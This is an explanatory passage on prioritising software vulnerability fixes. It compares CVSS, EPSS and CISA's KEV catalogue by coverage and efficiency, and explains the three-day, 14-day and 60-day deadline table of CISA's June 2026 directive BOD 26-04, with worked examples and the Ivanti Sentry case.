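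NIST also stopped routinely giving its own score to a flaw that the submitting organisation, often the vendor, has already scored. Other organisations were supplying most of the scores even before this change. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed the records of 38,368 flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, as each record stood 30 days after publication. NIST had scored about 20 per cent of the flaws, other organisations had scored 63 per cent, and the remaining 18 per cent had no usable score.

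Whose score an owner uses can matter a good deal. One flaw in the data, published on 19 December 2025, had a score of 9.9 after a week, from an organisation other than NIST. By day 30 NIST had rated it 8.8, which moved it below the cutoff for the top 5 per cent. CISA added it to the KEV catalogue on 11 March.

### EPSS: a forecast for the next 30 days

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) described the first version of EPSS, a formula with 16 inputs that was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. It predicted whether anyone would exploit a flaw within a year of its disclosure. In 2022, a working group at FIRST replaced it with a machine-learning model that predicts exploitation over the next 30 days, because owners told the group that they plan around the next patching cycle.

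The model learns from records of attacks detected by sensors that security companies and non-profit groups run around the world. The sensors include honeypots, which are decoy machines meant to attract attackers, and intrusion detectors on corporate networks. The records show whether any sensor detected an attempt to exploit a given flaw on a given day. The 2023 version of the model drew on 6.4 million such observations from July 2016 to December 2022, covering 12,243 of 192,035 flaws.

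The 2023 model of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) combines records of attempted attacks with 1,477 facts about the flaws, such as whether exploit code is public, whether hacking tools include it, how often people mention the flaw on social media, which vendor's product it affects and how old it is. The algorithm builds a series of decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the trees before it, to estimate the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw. EPSS updates these estimates every day. Jacobs and colleagues compared the model's forecasts with the attacks recorded in December 2022 and found a close match, so attackers should have tried to exploit about one in ten of the flaws given a 10 per cent chance.

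EPSS version 5 came out on 15 June 2026 and scores every published CVE, more than 318,000 in all. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, from the model's developer, Empirical Security, reports a test on data from 4 May. On a scale where random guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect ranking gets 1, the new version scored 0.633 and the old one 0.514. The developer was testing its own product, and the result can't be compared with the 0.78 that the 2023 model scored in a separate test, because the attack data have changed since then.

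An EPSS score estimates the chance that some sensor somewhere records an attempt to exploit a flaw, not the chance of an attack on a particular owner's systems. Most attempts reach few organisations. Tenable's *EPSS shows strong performance in predicting exploits* cites a 2024 study in which fewer than 5 per cent of exploited flaws affected more than one organisation in ten. The EPSS data also include failed attempts, attempts on machines that don't have the flaw, and some probing by researchers. In the ranking rule, EPSS is therefore more useful for comparing two flaws than as the probability itself.

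EPSS can also miss danger because sensors record only the attacks they are programmed to detect. Most sensors sit where corporate networks meet the internet, and Jacobs and colleagues warn that this leaves them poorly placed to detect attacks on medical devices and industrial controllers. Hellsten and colleagues found very low EPSS scores for equipment in power substations, which they attribute to criminals having little to gain there. Poor sensor coverage could also produce low scores, and we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

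A 30-day probability understates the risk to an owner who can patch only once a year. If the monthly chance stays at 1 per cent, the chance over a year is 1 − 0.99^(365/30), or about 11.5 per cent. Hellsten and colleagues use this conversion but call the constant monthly rate a naive assumption, and scores can change quickly. The flaw that NIST rated 8.8 had an EPSS score of 3.5 per cent a week after publication and 63.8 per cent after 30 days, so an owner who checked the score only in that first week would have missed the rise.

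### The KEV catalogue and what it leaves out

CISA started the KEV catalogue in November 2021 with Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 22-01. The directive required federal civilian agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date, normally within two weeks for recent flaws and six months for those with a CVE number from before 2021. BOD 26-04 replaced these deadlines in June 2026, but the catalogue continues, and many companies use it too.

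CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue when the flaw has a CVE number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have exploited it, and owners can take a clear action against it, such as installing the vendor's update. The catalogue held 866 entries at the end of 2022, 984 in August 2023 and 1,226 when researchers counted them for a 2025 study. At that rate it would hold between 1,500 and 1,600 by late 2026, about half of one per cent of all CVEs.

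The conditions for listing keep the catalogue short but leave gaps. If a vendor hasn't acknowledged a flaw or offered a remedy, attackers may exploit it for some time before CISA lists it. CISA records when it listed a flaw but not when the attacks began, so outsiders find it hard to measure the delay. Patrick Garrity writes in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that VulnCheck's own list often has evidence days, months or even years before CISA's. That is the company's own claim, but some of the flaws CISA adds are old. Poireault (2026) reports in *CISA Warns of Six Exploited Flaws in Microsoft, Linux and Citrix* that CISA added six flaws on 26 August 2026, only one of which dated from that year. Two were from 2015, and one of those had a CVSS score of just 5.1. A patch for a third, in Microsoft's database server, had been available for seven years. These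 entries may reflect slow listing, or attackers may have returned to old flaws because owners never fixed them.

In May 2025 researchers at NIST and CISA proposed a way to estimate what such lists miss. Their metric, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), combines a flaw's past EPSS scores, with one score, p, for each 30-day period:

LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that nobody exploited the flaw in that period, so their product is the chance that nobody ever did. A flaw that scored 5 per cent in each of twelve periods has a LEV of 46 per cent. If 1,000 flaws had that history, about 460 of them should have been exploited, and an analyst can compare that total with the number in the catalogue. However, LEV doesn't identify which 460, and small errors in the scores accumulate. If the true monthly chance was 2 per cent instead of 5, the correct figure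 is 22 per cent, not 46. The formula also treats the periods as independent, although a flaw that attackers ignored for eleven months is probably less attractive than its scores suggested. LEV seems better suited to checking how complete a list is than to deciding which machine to patch next.

### Coverage and efficiency

Researchers compare ranking rules with two measures. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a rule catches, and efficiency is the share of the flaws fixed that were exploited:

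coverage = exploited flaws that the rule selects ÷ all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws that the rule selects ÷ all flaws that the rule selects

Efficiency is 100 per cent minus the overtriage rate. Coverage corresponds to the share of critical patients whom the responders tagged red after the hypothetical bombing, which was 16 out of 20. A rule can easily do well on just one of these measures, since fixing everything gives full coverage and fixing only one flaw that is certainly under attack gives full efficiency.

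Suppose an organisation has a backlog of 10,000 flaws, and attackers somewhere will try to exploit 380 of them in the next 30 days. The table applies proportions measured on real CVEs to this backlog. The CVSS and EPSS proportions come from Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, published in March 2025, and the KEV catalogue proportions come from the December 2022 test by Jacobs and colleagues.

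| Rule | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws among them | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 7 or more | 5,070 | 283 | 6% | 74% |
| EPSS, with a cutoff chosen to match that coverage | 600 | 282 | 47% | 74% |
| KEV catalogue | 50 | 27 | 54% | 7% |

CVSS and EPSS catch practically the same number of exploited flaws, but CVSS takes more than eight times the work. An organisation that can fix 600 flaws a month would need more than eight months to finish the CVSS list. That capacity is not unusually low. Jacobs and colleagues cite research on hundreds of companies in which the typical firm fixed about 15.5 per cent of its open flaws in a month and a quarter fixed less than 6.6 per cent.

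Raising the CVSS cutoff is of limited help. By Empirical Security's figures, 2.3 per cent of CVEs score 9.9 or more and account for 9.5 per cent of those exploited, while 10 per cent score 9.8 or more and account for 30 per cent. In the invented backlog, 230 flaws score at least 9.9 and another 770 score exactly 9.8. An organisation that could fix 600 flaws would fix the 230, then need some other way to choose 370 of the 770. If it chose them at random, it would fix about 74 exploited flaws in total, compared with 282 if it used EPSS to choose the same number of fixes.

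The KEV catalogue produces a very short list, and about half the flaws on it will be attacked again within the month. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) points out that the catalogue doesn't rank the flaws it lists, but an owner who can fix all 50 doesn't need a ranking. Fixing those 50 first and then working down the EPSS list would take at most 650 jobs.

The 380 exploited flaws make up 3.8 per cent of the backlog, which is higher than VulnCheck's estimate of 1.4 per cent, mainly because EPSS counts any recorded attempt, including failures. The definition of "exploited" greatly affects the published comparisons.

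### How the signals have performed in tests

Early research mainly showed that CVSS is a weak guide to attacks. In *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), Allodi and Massacci used the method that doctors had used in the 1950s to link smoking with lung cancer. Their cases were flaws that Symantec, an antivirus company, had seen attackers exploit. They drew controls from a public archive of exploit code, a set of 114 flaws targeted by ready-made kits that criminals sold, and the NVD. They chose controls that could do similar damage to the cases, then estimated how much a medium or high CVSS score raised the chance of exploitation.

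A 2013 preprint found that higher-scoring flaws were more likely to be exploited than low-scoring ones, by 3.5 percentage points among flaws in the NVD, 10.5 points among those with public exploit code and 62 points among those in criminals' exploit kits. It compared these figures with seat belts, which reduce deaths in car crashes by 43 per cent, and concluded that fixing flaws by CVSS score alone gives a negligible benefit. That may be slightly harsh, since 5 per cent of the higher-scoring flaws in the NVD sample were exploited, against 1.4 per cent of the low-scoring ones. But the other 95 per cent of higher-scoring flaws had no recorded attacks, though Symantec's data left out attacks aimed at a single organisation.

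The 2023 paper by Jacobs and colleagues tested EPSS against the attacks that sensors recorded in December 2022. Fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82 per cent of the exploited flaws, but would have required fixing 58 per cent of all CVEs. Using EPSS would have achieved the same coverage by fixing 7.3 per cent. The KEV catalogue had an efficiency of 53 per cent and a coverage of 5.9 per cent. Metasploit, a popular hacking toolkit, did better on both measures, with 60.5 and 14.9 per cent. These tests favour EPSS to some degree, because its developers ran them and because the test data came from the same sensors as the training data.

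Newer work tests the signals against other records of exploitation and finds much more mixed results. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) checked the past monthly EPSS scores of the 1,226 flaws then in the KEV catalogue. Only 19.9 per cent had an EPSS score of 50 per cent or more before CISA listed them, and 22.4 per cent had no earlier score. The paper also examined 600 Microsoft flaws from April to July 2024, 13 of which were in the catalogue. EPSS gave nine of the 13 a score below 10 per cent and hadn't scored three. Twelve of the 13 had a CVSS score of 7 or more, but so did most of the 600. *FORGE* (2026) cites two more studies in which EPSS scores were often low or missing when flaws entered the catalogue.

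A cutoff of 50 per cent is a severe test, since EPSS gives most flaws a probability close to zero and the 2023 model reached its 82 per cent coverage with a cutoff of 8.8 per cent. Koscinski and colleagues' figures are strong evidence against waiting for a high EPSS score, but weaker evidence against using EPSS to rank flaws. The missing scores are still a problem, because the model has no data from which to score a flaw that attackers exploit before its disclosure.

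*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) tested the signals against vendors' reports of exploitation. By that measure, the KEV catalogue had a coverage of 86.7 per cent, compared with the 5.9 per cent that Jacobs and colleagues measured, and CVSS had an efficiency of 0.5 per cent. The catalogue and vendors' reports both depend on somebody investigating an attack and writing it up, whereas sensors also detect large numbers of automated attempts on old flaws. The 86.7 per cent figure is therefore more relevant to an owner worried about intruders that investigators have documented, and the 5.9 per cent figure to one with many neglected machines on the internet.

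The comparison by Martinuz and Ceravolo comes closest to an owner's real position because it uses only the scores available at the time and limits each signal to the same number of flaws. Thirty days after each flaw's publication, they used each signal to select 5 per cent of the flaws. They then counted how many of those entered the KEV catalogue in the following 180 days, excluding flaws already in it.

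| Publication period | Flaws each signal could select | Later KEV entries | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 1,919 | 40 | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| 1 January to 31 March 2026 | 758 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Choosing at random would have caught about two of the 40 in 2025, so EPSS did about eight times as well as chance and CVSS two and a half times as well. The CVSS result also depended on luck, because many flaws had the same score. Only 241 scored above 9.8, which left 1,678 places for the 3,743 that scored exactly 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places with the earliest published flaws. Even the luckiest choice among the tied flaws would have raised the CVSS total only to nine, still well short of EPSS.

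In early 2026 CVSS came out slightly ahead, but a different way of breaking ties could have given it anywhere from one to five of the 11 cases. That is too few cases to show whether EPSS has stopped working or still works as well as it did. Version 5 of EPSS came too late for either period. The most useful finding for owners may be that both signals missed more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed, so an owner who relies on either has to keep checking CISA's catalogue and be ready to interrupt other work.

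### Does a list of known attacks only protect the second victim?

One objection to the KEV catalogue is that it lists a flaw only after somebody has been attacked through it. An owner who waits for a listing before fixing a flaw risks being among the first victims, and if every owner waits, the first victims are always unprotected.

But evidence of real attacks is rare and reliable. CISA lists half of one per cent of CVEs as exploited, few enough that even a small organisation can treat every listed flaw in its systems as urgent. Jacobs and colleagues found that sensors recorded new exploitation attempts against about half of the listed flaws within a month, compared with about 6 per cent of flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more. A listing can also protect the many organisations that attackers have not yet reached. If 10,000 organisations run a product, attackers will eventually hit 500 of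 them, and CISA lists the flaw after the first 20, a quick response can still protect up to 480. The study that Tenable cites suggests that such limited spread is normal.

This defence works less well when attackers move fast. Of the 132 flaws from 2025 that Martinuz and Ceravolo followed, CISA listed 70 as exploited within a week of publication, 22 more by day 30 and the other 40 later. For those 70, a forecast made at the end of the first week would have been too late. How quickly owners responded to these flaws mattered far more than which signal they used, and most organisations in Verizon's data were slow.

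EPSS gives some protection to the first victims of flaws that CISA lists later. It picked out 16 of the 40 from 2025 in advance. An owner can also use the ranking rule to decide whether to wait for a listing. A firm that could restore a test server in an hour loses little by leaving its flaws until they appear in the catalogue. A hospital should not wait to patch its patient-records server if the flaw is reachable from the internet, because being the first victim would do so much harm that even a small probability of it justifies the work. In other cases, waiting for evidence is reasonable only while attackers exploit a small share of flaws, which they do partly because working exploits have been expensive to build.

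## Turning a ranking into deadlines: the US federal rule of June 2026

A ranking puts flaws in order but doesn't limit how long any of them may wait. The invented hospital that patched its gateway first could leave its records server unpatched for a year without breaking its own rule. Deadlines set that limit, and they let a government check whether its agencies are keeping up. On 10 June 2026, CISA set new deadlines for US federal civilian agencies in Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, which bases each deadline on the answers to four yes-or-no questions.

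A binding operational directive is a compulsory order under federal law. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that these orders don't cover national security systems or certain systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. CISA can't impose them on companies or state governments, though it encourages everyone to follow this one. The directive replaced BOD 22-01, which had set the old KEV deadlines, and a 2019 directive that had allowed 15 days for critical flaws on internet-facing systems. Revoking the old rules also ended agencies' duty to set priorities by CVSS score, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. CISA's stated reason for hurrying was that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on those who haven't installed it.

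### A table in place of a score

CISA built the directive on a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in which an analyst answers a few questions about a flaw and uses a table to find the action that matches the answers. Nucleus Security's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* describes a version with four questions. The analyst asks how far exploitation has gone (none, demonstration code only, or real attacks), whether attackers could automate the attack, whether it would give them partial or total control, and how badly it would hurt the organisation's mission and people's well-being (low, medium or high). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations, each leading to one of three actions, which are track, attend or act.

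Two very different flaws can both have a CVSS score of 8.8, and a manager can't tell from the score whether to call staff in at the weekend. Whoever writes a policy as a table has to choose an action for every combination of factors, and anyone who disagrees can point to the row they would change. But hundreds of flaws may share a deadline, and the table doesn't help to order them. An owner could use EPSS for that. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs, whom Mascellino interviewed, advises combining KEV status, EPSS and knowledge of one's own network.

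### Four questions, sixteen combinations

For federal agencies CISA reduced SSVC to these questions:

1. Is the system publicly exposed? It is if people without an account, or people the agency has no reason to trust, can reach it over a public network, wherever the machine stands.
2. Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
3. Can attackers reliably automate the attack? The answer is yes if software can do all the work of finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and running it.
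4. Would a successful attack give partial or total control? Total means complete control of the vulnerable software, or access to all the information on the system.

Exposure depends on the machine, so the same flaw can have different deadlines on two machines. The agency has to determine exposure, and CISA has committed to publishing the other three answers for every CVE.

*How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists all sixteen combinations. They appear here in order from the shortest deadline to the longest.

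| In KEV catalogue | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | No | Total | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
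| Yes | No | No | Total | 14 days |
| Yes | No | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| No | Yes | No | Total | 14 days |
| No | Yes | No | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | Yes | Total | 60 days |
| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Total | Next system upgrade |
| No | No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade |

"Next system upgrade" means the fix can wait until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, so the deadline is an event rather than a date.

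Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that flaws with three or more of the four attributes need a fix within three days, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. His statement matches the table. With fewer than three, the deadline also depends on which attributes apply. A single "yes" means 14 days for the KEV catalogue, 60 days for exposure or automation, and no fixed date for total control.

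Some published explanations get individual rows wrong. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) puts every KEV flaw that gives total control in the three-day tier, but agencies have 14 days if the machine is not exposed and attackers can't automate the attack. Automox, which sells patching software, makes the opposite mistake. It relaxes the deadline for an automatable KEV flaw that gives total control once the machine is off the internet, but agencies still have only three days. CISA presumably kept the short deadline because an intruder who already has a foothold can run an automated exploit against hundreds of internal machines in minutes.

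The federal rule uses exposure, KEV status and automation in place of the probability of attack in the ranking rule for systems, and its question about control covers part of the loss. It drops SSVC's question about mission and well-being, so a server that holds canteen menus and one that holds disability claims get the same deadline if their other answers match. It also leaves out effort, so a flaw that takes ten minutes to fix may wait as long as one that takes a month.

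There are reasons to leave a system's importance out of the deadlines. If agencies could extend a deadline by calling a system unimportant, many would, and CISA would struggle to check their claims. Agencies can also patch before a deadline, so a sensible one will patch the disability claims system first. But the omission gives some weight to a complaint from Sunil Gottumukkala, who runs the security company Averlon. Mascellino reports him saying that knowing attackers use a flaw is half the job, and that the other half is knowing whether it matters in your own network.

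### Two flaws followed through the table

Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in an agency's internet-facing file-transfer server. Attackers could exploit it automatically to take total control, though nobody has done so yet. The agency has three days to fix it. Its staff can't test the patch in that time, so they change a firewall rule to cut the server off from the internet, which extends the deadline to 60 days. If CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue on day 20, the agency again has three days to fix it and must also check the server for intruders, even though the server is still offline.

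Suppose a remote-access gateway has a flaw that is already in the KEV catalogue and gives attackers total control, but that they have to exploit by hand, one target at a time. The agency has three days to fix it and must do the forensic check if staff use the gateway from home, but has 14 days and no check to do if an identical gateway is in an internal test laboratory.

Disconnecting a machine lengthens the deadline in six of the eight pairs of rows that differ only in exposure, including all four pairs outside the KEV catalogue. The deadline stays the same for KEV flaws that are automatable and give total control, and for KEV flaws with neither property. Tenable analysed the flaws that CISA has labelled and put the share that gain time at 76.7 per cent. The table implies that nearly all of them should, because KEV flaws are a small fraction of the total, so Tenable presumably used a narrower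 definition of gaining time.

A patch normally fixes flaws in one product, while a firewall change extends the deadline for almost every flaw on the machine, including flaws that nobody has found yet. Closing off exposed systems is therefore an unusually good use of scarce hours when AI tools are finding new flaws every week. It also leaves more time to test patches properly. However, it inconveniences people who used the machine from outside, and the machine still needs patching, though less urgently, because an attacker who gets into the network another way could reach it from there.

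### How the clock runs

The deadlines count calendar days. According to ENKVA's security newsletter *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026), the clock starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency finds it on a machine, whichever comes first. An agency that discovers a forgotten server three weeks after a listing is already late. Read literally, the rule would also make a flaw overdue on the day CISA listed it if the agency had found it a week earlier. The due dates CISA published in June avoided this by counting from the listing.

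The deadlines change when the answers change. A listing shortens them, and disconnecting a machine from the internet usually lengthens them. If deadlines were fixed, an agency would get no extra time for taking a vulnerable machine offline and would have no formal reason to hurry when attacks began.

Exposure is the one answer an agency might be tempted to get wrong. According to Automox, a machine counts as exposed if any detection method shows that outsiders can reach it, or if the agency doesn't know. An agency that doesn't know therefore gets a shorter deadline, which rewards keeping a good inventory. Wrongly answering "not exposed" is more dangerous. Synack's *BOD 26-04 Makes Exploitability the Priority Signal* points out that this mistake can extend a deadline from three days to 60. Synack sells security testing that catches such mistakes, but the table confirms both figures.

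The forensic check exists because a patch keeps out new intruders without removing one who is already inside, as CISA's announcement explained, which HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* reprinted. CISA's accompanying guidance spreads the work over 72 hours from the listing. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the recommended schedule:

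- Within two hours, staff work out whether the flaw calls for a check and assemble a team that communicates over channels the intruder can't be reading.
- Within a day, they copy whatever the machine holds in memory, which disappears when somebody switches it off, and only then install the patch. They also start to contain any intrusion.
- On the second day, they look for stolen data, misused accounts and signs that the intruder moved to other machines.
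- On the third day, they write a report and recommend what to do next.

The deadline and the check conflict in the first few hours, because an agency that rushes to patch and restart may destroy the evidence it needs for the check.

### What counts as a fix

In the directive, remediation also covers mitigations. Qualys' *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026) lists isolating the system, mitigating the flaw and uninstalling the software among the qualifying actions.

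It makes sense to count mitigations because the aim is to prevent attacks, and a firewall rule that takes an hour may remove most of the risk that a patch would remove in a week. If only patches counted, an agency with a good mitigation in place would still have to pull staff off other urgent work, or skip testing, to meet its deadline. But a mitigation is easy to undo. A technician who doesn't know why a rule exists may delete it two years later, while the flaw is still there.

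CISA seems aware of this. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley interprets CISA's published answers to agencies' questions as making the specific patch the default and requiring agencies to contact CISA when installing it would cause severe difficulty. It is therefore unclear how freely CISA will accept mitigations. The US state of Maryland took a simpler approach in March 2026. Maryland DoIT's *Binding Operational Directive* (2026) gives a state agency seven days after a report about a public-facing system to patch it, disconnect it, ask for an extension or formally accept the risk.

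### The arithmetic for 10,000 findings

Before issuing the directive, CISA applied the four questions to the vulnerabilities at one large civilian agency. Only 1 per cent fell into the three-day tier, and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tenable adds that CISA counted each instance, so one flaw on 500 laptops counted 500 times.

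Suppose CISA's percentages apply to another agency that has 10,000 such findings on the day the rule takes effect. The other 39 per cent must fall into the 14-day and 60-day tiers. The split used below, 9 and 30 per cent, is an assumption.

| Deadline | Share | Findings | Total due by then | Fixes needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1% (CISA) | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| 14 days | 9% (assumed) | 900 | 1,000 | 71 |
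| 60 days | 30% (assumed) | 3,000 | 4,000 | 67 |
| Next upgrade | 60% (CISA) | 6,000 | no date | none |

The last column divides the total due by the number of days. A team that makes 71 fixes a day, working in order of deadline, meets every date. Without the deferral tier, it would need 167 a day to clear all 10,000 in 60 days.

Jacobs and colleagues cite research in which a typical company fixed about 15.5 per cent of its open flaws in a month. At that rate, the team here would make 1,550 fixes a month, or about 52 a day. It would finish the 100 urgent findings in two days, but by day 14 it would have made only 723 of the 1,000 fixes due, and by day 60 about 3,100 of the 4,000. To meet both deadlines, it would need to work nearly 40 per cent faster. Most of the strain therefore comes from the 14-day tier, although the three-day tier got most of the attention in June. If 20 per cent of the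 findings belonged in the 14-day tier instead of 9 per cent, the team would need to make 150 fixes a day.

The number of fixes is an imperfect measure of the work, though, because a single firewall may need an engineer and an evening's downtime, while one Windows update closes many findings at once. The three-day tier also includes the forensic checks. Suppose 30 of the 100 urgent findings are on separate machines that each need a 12-hour check. That is 360 hours of work. One person working eight hours a day can do 24 hours of it in three days, so the agency needs 15 people for the checks alone. If each urgent patch takes an hour, the patching needs just over four people.

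### Whether three days is feasible

Tod Beardsley used to run the section of CISA that managed the KEV catalogue and now works at the network-scanning company runZero. CyberScoop reports that Beardsley expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. In a post written with a runZero colleague, Beardsley counted 31 KEV entries that already had three-day deadlines when the directive came out, and expected many more.

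According to AFCEA, Butera replied that CISA had chosen three days instead of 24 hours because agencies could meet that deadline. He said CISA had tested the timelines with a few agencies beforehand, was giving everyone 180 days to prepare, and could help with the forensic analysis. He also expected the deferrals to free staff for urgent work.

Beardsley was right about frequency. Four of the five flaws that CISA added to the KEV catalogue between 11 and 16 June got a three-day deadline. The fifth, in a Cisco network controller, got two weeks because an attacker has to log in before exploiting it. This is compatible with CISA's 1 per cent, which describes findings on one agency's machines. Most of those findings have nothing to do with the latest listings.

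The evidence on whether agencies can meet the deadlines is less favourable. In Verizon's data, the median time to fully patch a KEV flaw was 43 days. The old directive made agencies report their progress but did not punish those that missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Calderone asks who will make sure that agencies assess their risks properly, given the deep cuts to CISA's budget and staff. A three-day deadline looks achievable for an agency that has few exposed gateways, a current inventory and staff on duty at weekends, but an agency that doesn't meet all three conditions will probably miss it.

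Action1, another seller of patching software, argues in *CISA BOD 26-04* that 72 hours may be too long. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft business software before Oracle released a patch on 10 June, and CISA listed the flaw two days later with a deadline of 15 June. No deadline, however short, would have protected an agency hit in early June. Its best hope was that the forensic check would find the intruder.

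### Missing labels

Agencies can use the table only if somebody has answered its questions. CISA says it publishes the three answers about the flaw itself for every CVE, but Garrity found that only 45.8 per cent of CVEs had CISA's labels for automation and control when the directive came out. For the rest, agencies would have to judge for themselves. VulnCheck sells its own labels and says they cover 90 per cent.

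The gap is smaller in practice than it sounds. For flaws outside the KEV catalogue on machines that are not exposed, which must be most findings in a large agency, the deadline depends only on whether attackers could automate the attack, not on the degree of control. Getting that wrong moves a flaw between the 60-day tier and the next upgrade, but not into the three-day tier.

Caution still adds a lot of work, however. Suppose the agency in the example has no labels for 54.2 per cent of the 6,000 findings it would like to defer, and treats those as automatable to be safe. Then 3,252 findings move to the 60-day tier, and the team needs to make 121 fixes a day instead of 71. The effect is greater on exposed machines, where the same assumption cuts the deadline for a flaw that gives total control from 14 days to three.

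FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for use by federal agencies, has added a rule that providers must assume an attack is automatable unless they have evidence that it isn't (FedRAMP, 2026). The rule seems reasonable now that AI tools can automate steps that used to need an expert. Under this rule, a vendor's statement, without evidence, that a flaw is "difficult to exploit" won't give a provider extra time to fix it.

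### Flaws that attackers combine, and flaws with no patch

The table treats every flaw separately, but attackers often use several in sequence, one to get into a machine and another to take control of it. CISA's August listings included a 2015 flaw in libuser, a component that manages user accounts on Linux systems. ComplianceHub.Wiki describes it as useless to anyone who has not already broken into the machine, which is why it got a two-week deadline while remotely exploitable flaws got three days. Two weeks is reasonable if the machine is otherwise secure. But if it also has an unpatched flaw that lets outsiders in with limited rights, an attacker can combine the two to take full control, even if neither flaw alone qualifies for the three-day deadline.

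Beardsley raises the harder question of whether a newly discovered flaw that lets traffic straight through a firewall makes all the machines behind it count as publicly exposed, even if nobody has exploited the flaw yet. Beardsley hopes that exploitation would change their status but expects agencies to struggle with such cases. If the machines do count as exposed, the deadlines for thousands of findings could shorten at once. The practical answer is to patch the firewall first, whatever the table implies for the machines behind it.

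The KEV catalogue offers a partial safeguard. When attackers combine two flaws, investigators often find both, and once CISA lists them, each has a deadline of at most 14 days. But this works only after somebody has been attacked, and it doesn't cover the 60 per cent of findings that agencies may leave until the next upgrade. On its own, each of those flaws is unattractive to an outside attacker, though an intruder who is already inside and working by hand could use any of them.

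Wiley's lawyers identify two other gaps. The guidance does not deal with flaws that have no patch, or with flaws that attackers are exploiting before CISA lists them. The second gap is limited, because an exposed, automatable flaw that gives total control has a three-day deadline whether or not CISA has listed it. This partly answers the objection that a list of known attacks protects only later victims. Flaws without a patch are harder to handle, because CISA lists a flaw only when owners can take clear action against it. If a flaw has no patch or workaround, CISA may leave it out of the catalogue, which would give agencies a longer deadline for a flaw they can do less about. They can still isolate or remove the affected system if they can manage without it.

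### The first test: Ivanti Sentry

CISA first used the three-day rule the day after publishing it, for a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway between employees' phones and an organisation's internal systems. The flaw had a CVSS score of 10 and let anyone who could reach the device run commands on it with full rights and no password. Ivanti released patches on 10 June. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on Thursday 11 June and gave agencies until Sunday 14 June, which left them one ordinary working day. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, noted that exploit code was already public.

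Ivanti disputed the urgency, saying that only honeypots had been attacked, according to SecurityWeek's *Ivanti Sentry Exploitation Attempts Hitting Honeypots*. An attacker needs to reach the device's management port, which owners should never open to the internet, and Ivanti said that honeypots often leave it open on purpose. CISA also noted in its entry that certain secure settings make the vulnerable part unreachable from outside. However, a short summary in OffSeq's *CISA orders feds to patch actively exploited Ivanti flaw by Sunday* reports that Shadowserver, a non-profit group that scans the internet, found that attackers had installed hidden access on exposed devices soon after the patch came out. OffSeq labels the summary as AI analysis, so it is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, Ivanti's account was incomplete.

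The dispute hardly mattered for devices open to the internet. A flaw that is exposed, automatable and gives total control has a three-day deadline even outside the KEV catalogue, so the listing added only the forensic check. For devices that owners had set up properly, the listing cut the deadline from 60 days to three and added the check, because the table allows no extra time for internal machines with an exploited, automatable flaw of this kind. An agency with a well-configured Sentry could avoid the weekend's work only by persuading CISA that its settings already counted as a mitigation. If Ivanti was right about the honeypots, the rule made careful owners do urgent work because of attacks on machines that nobody was using. That is overtriage, though the extra work was a small burden compared with the harm from an intruder on a gateway.

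### What applies from 7 December 2026

Agencies had to start revising their policies in June and their procedures by August. From 7 December they must follow the whole table. They must evaluate every finding by the four questions, fix it by the resulting date, keep an up-to-date record of which of their machines outsiders can reach, and report their progress through a federal dashboard. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* notes that they must also be able to justify their priorities, above all when they defer a fix.

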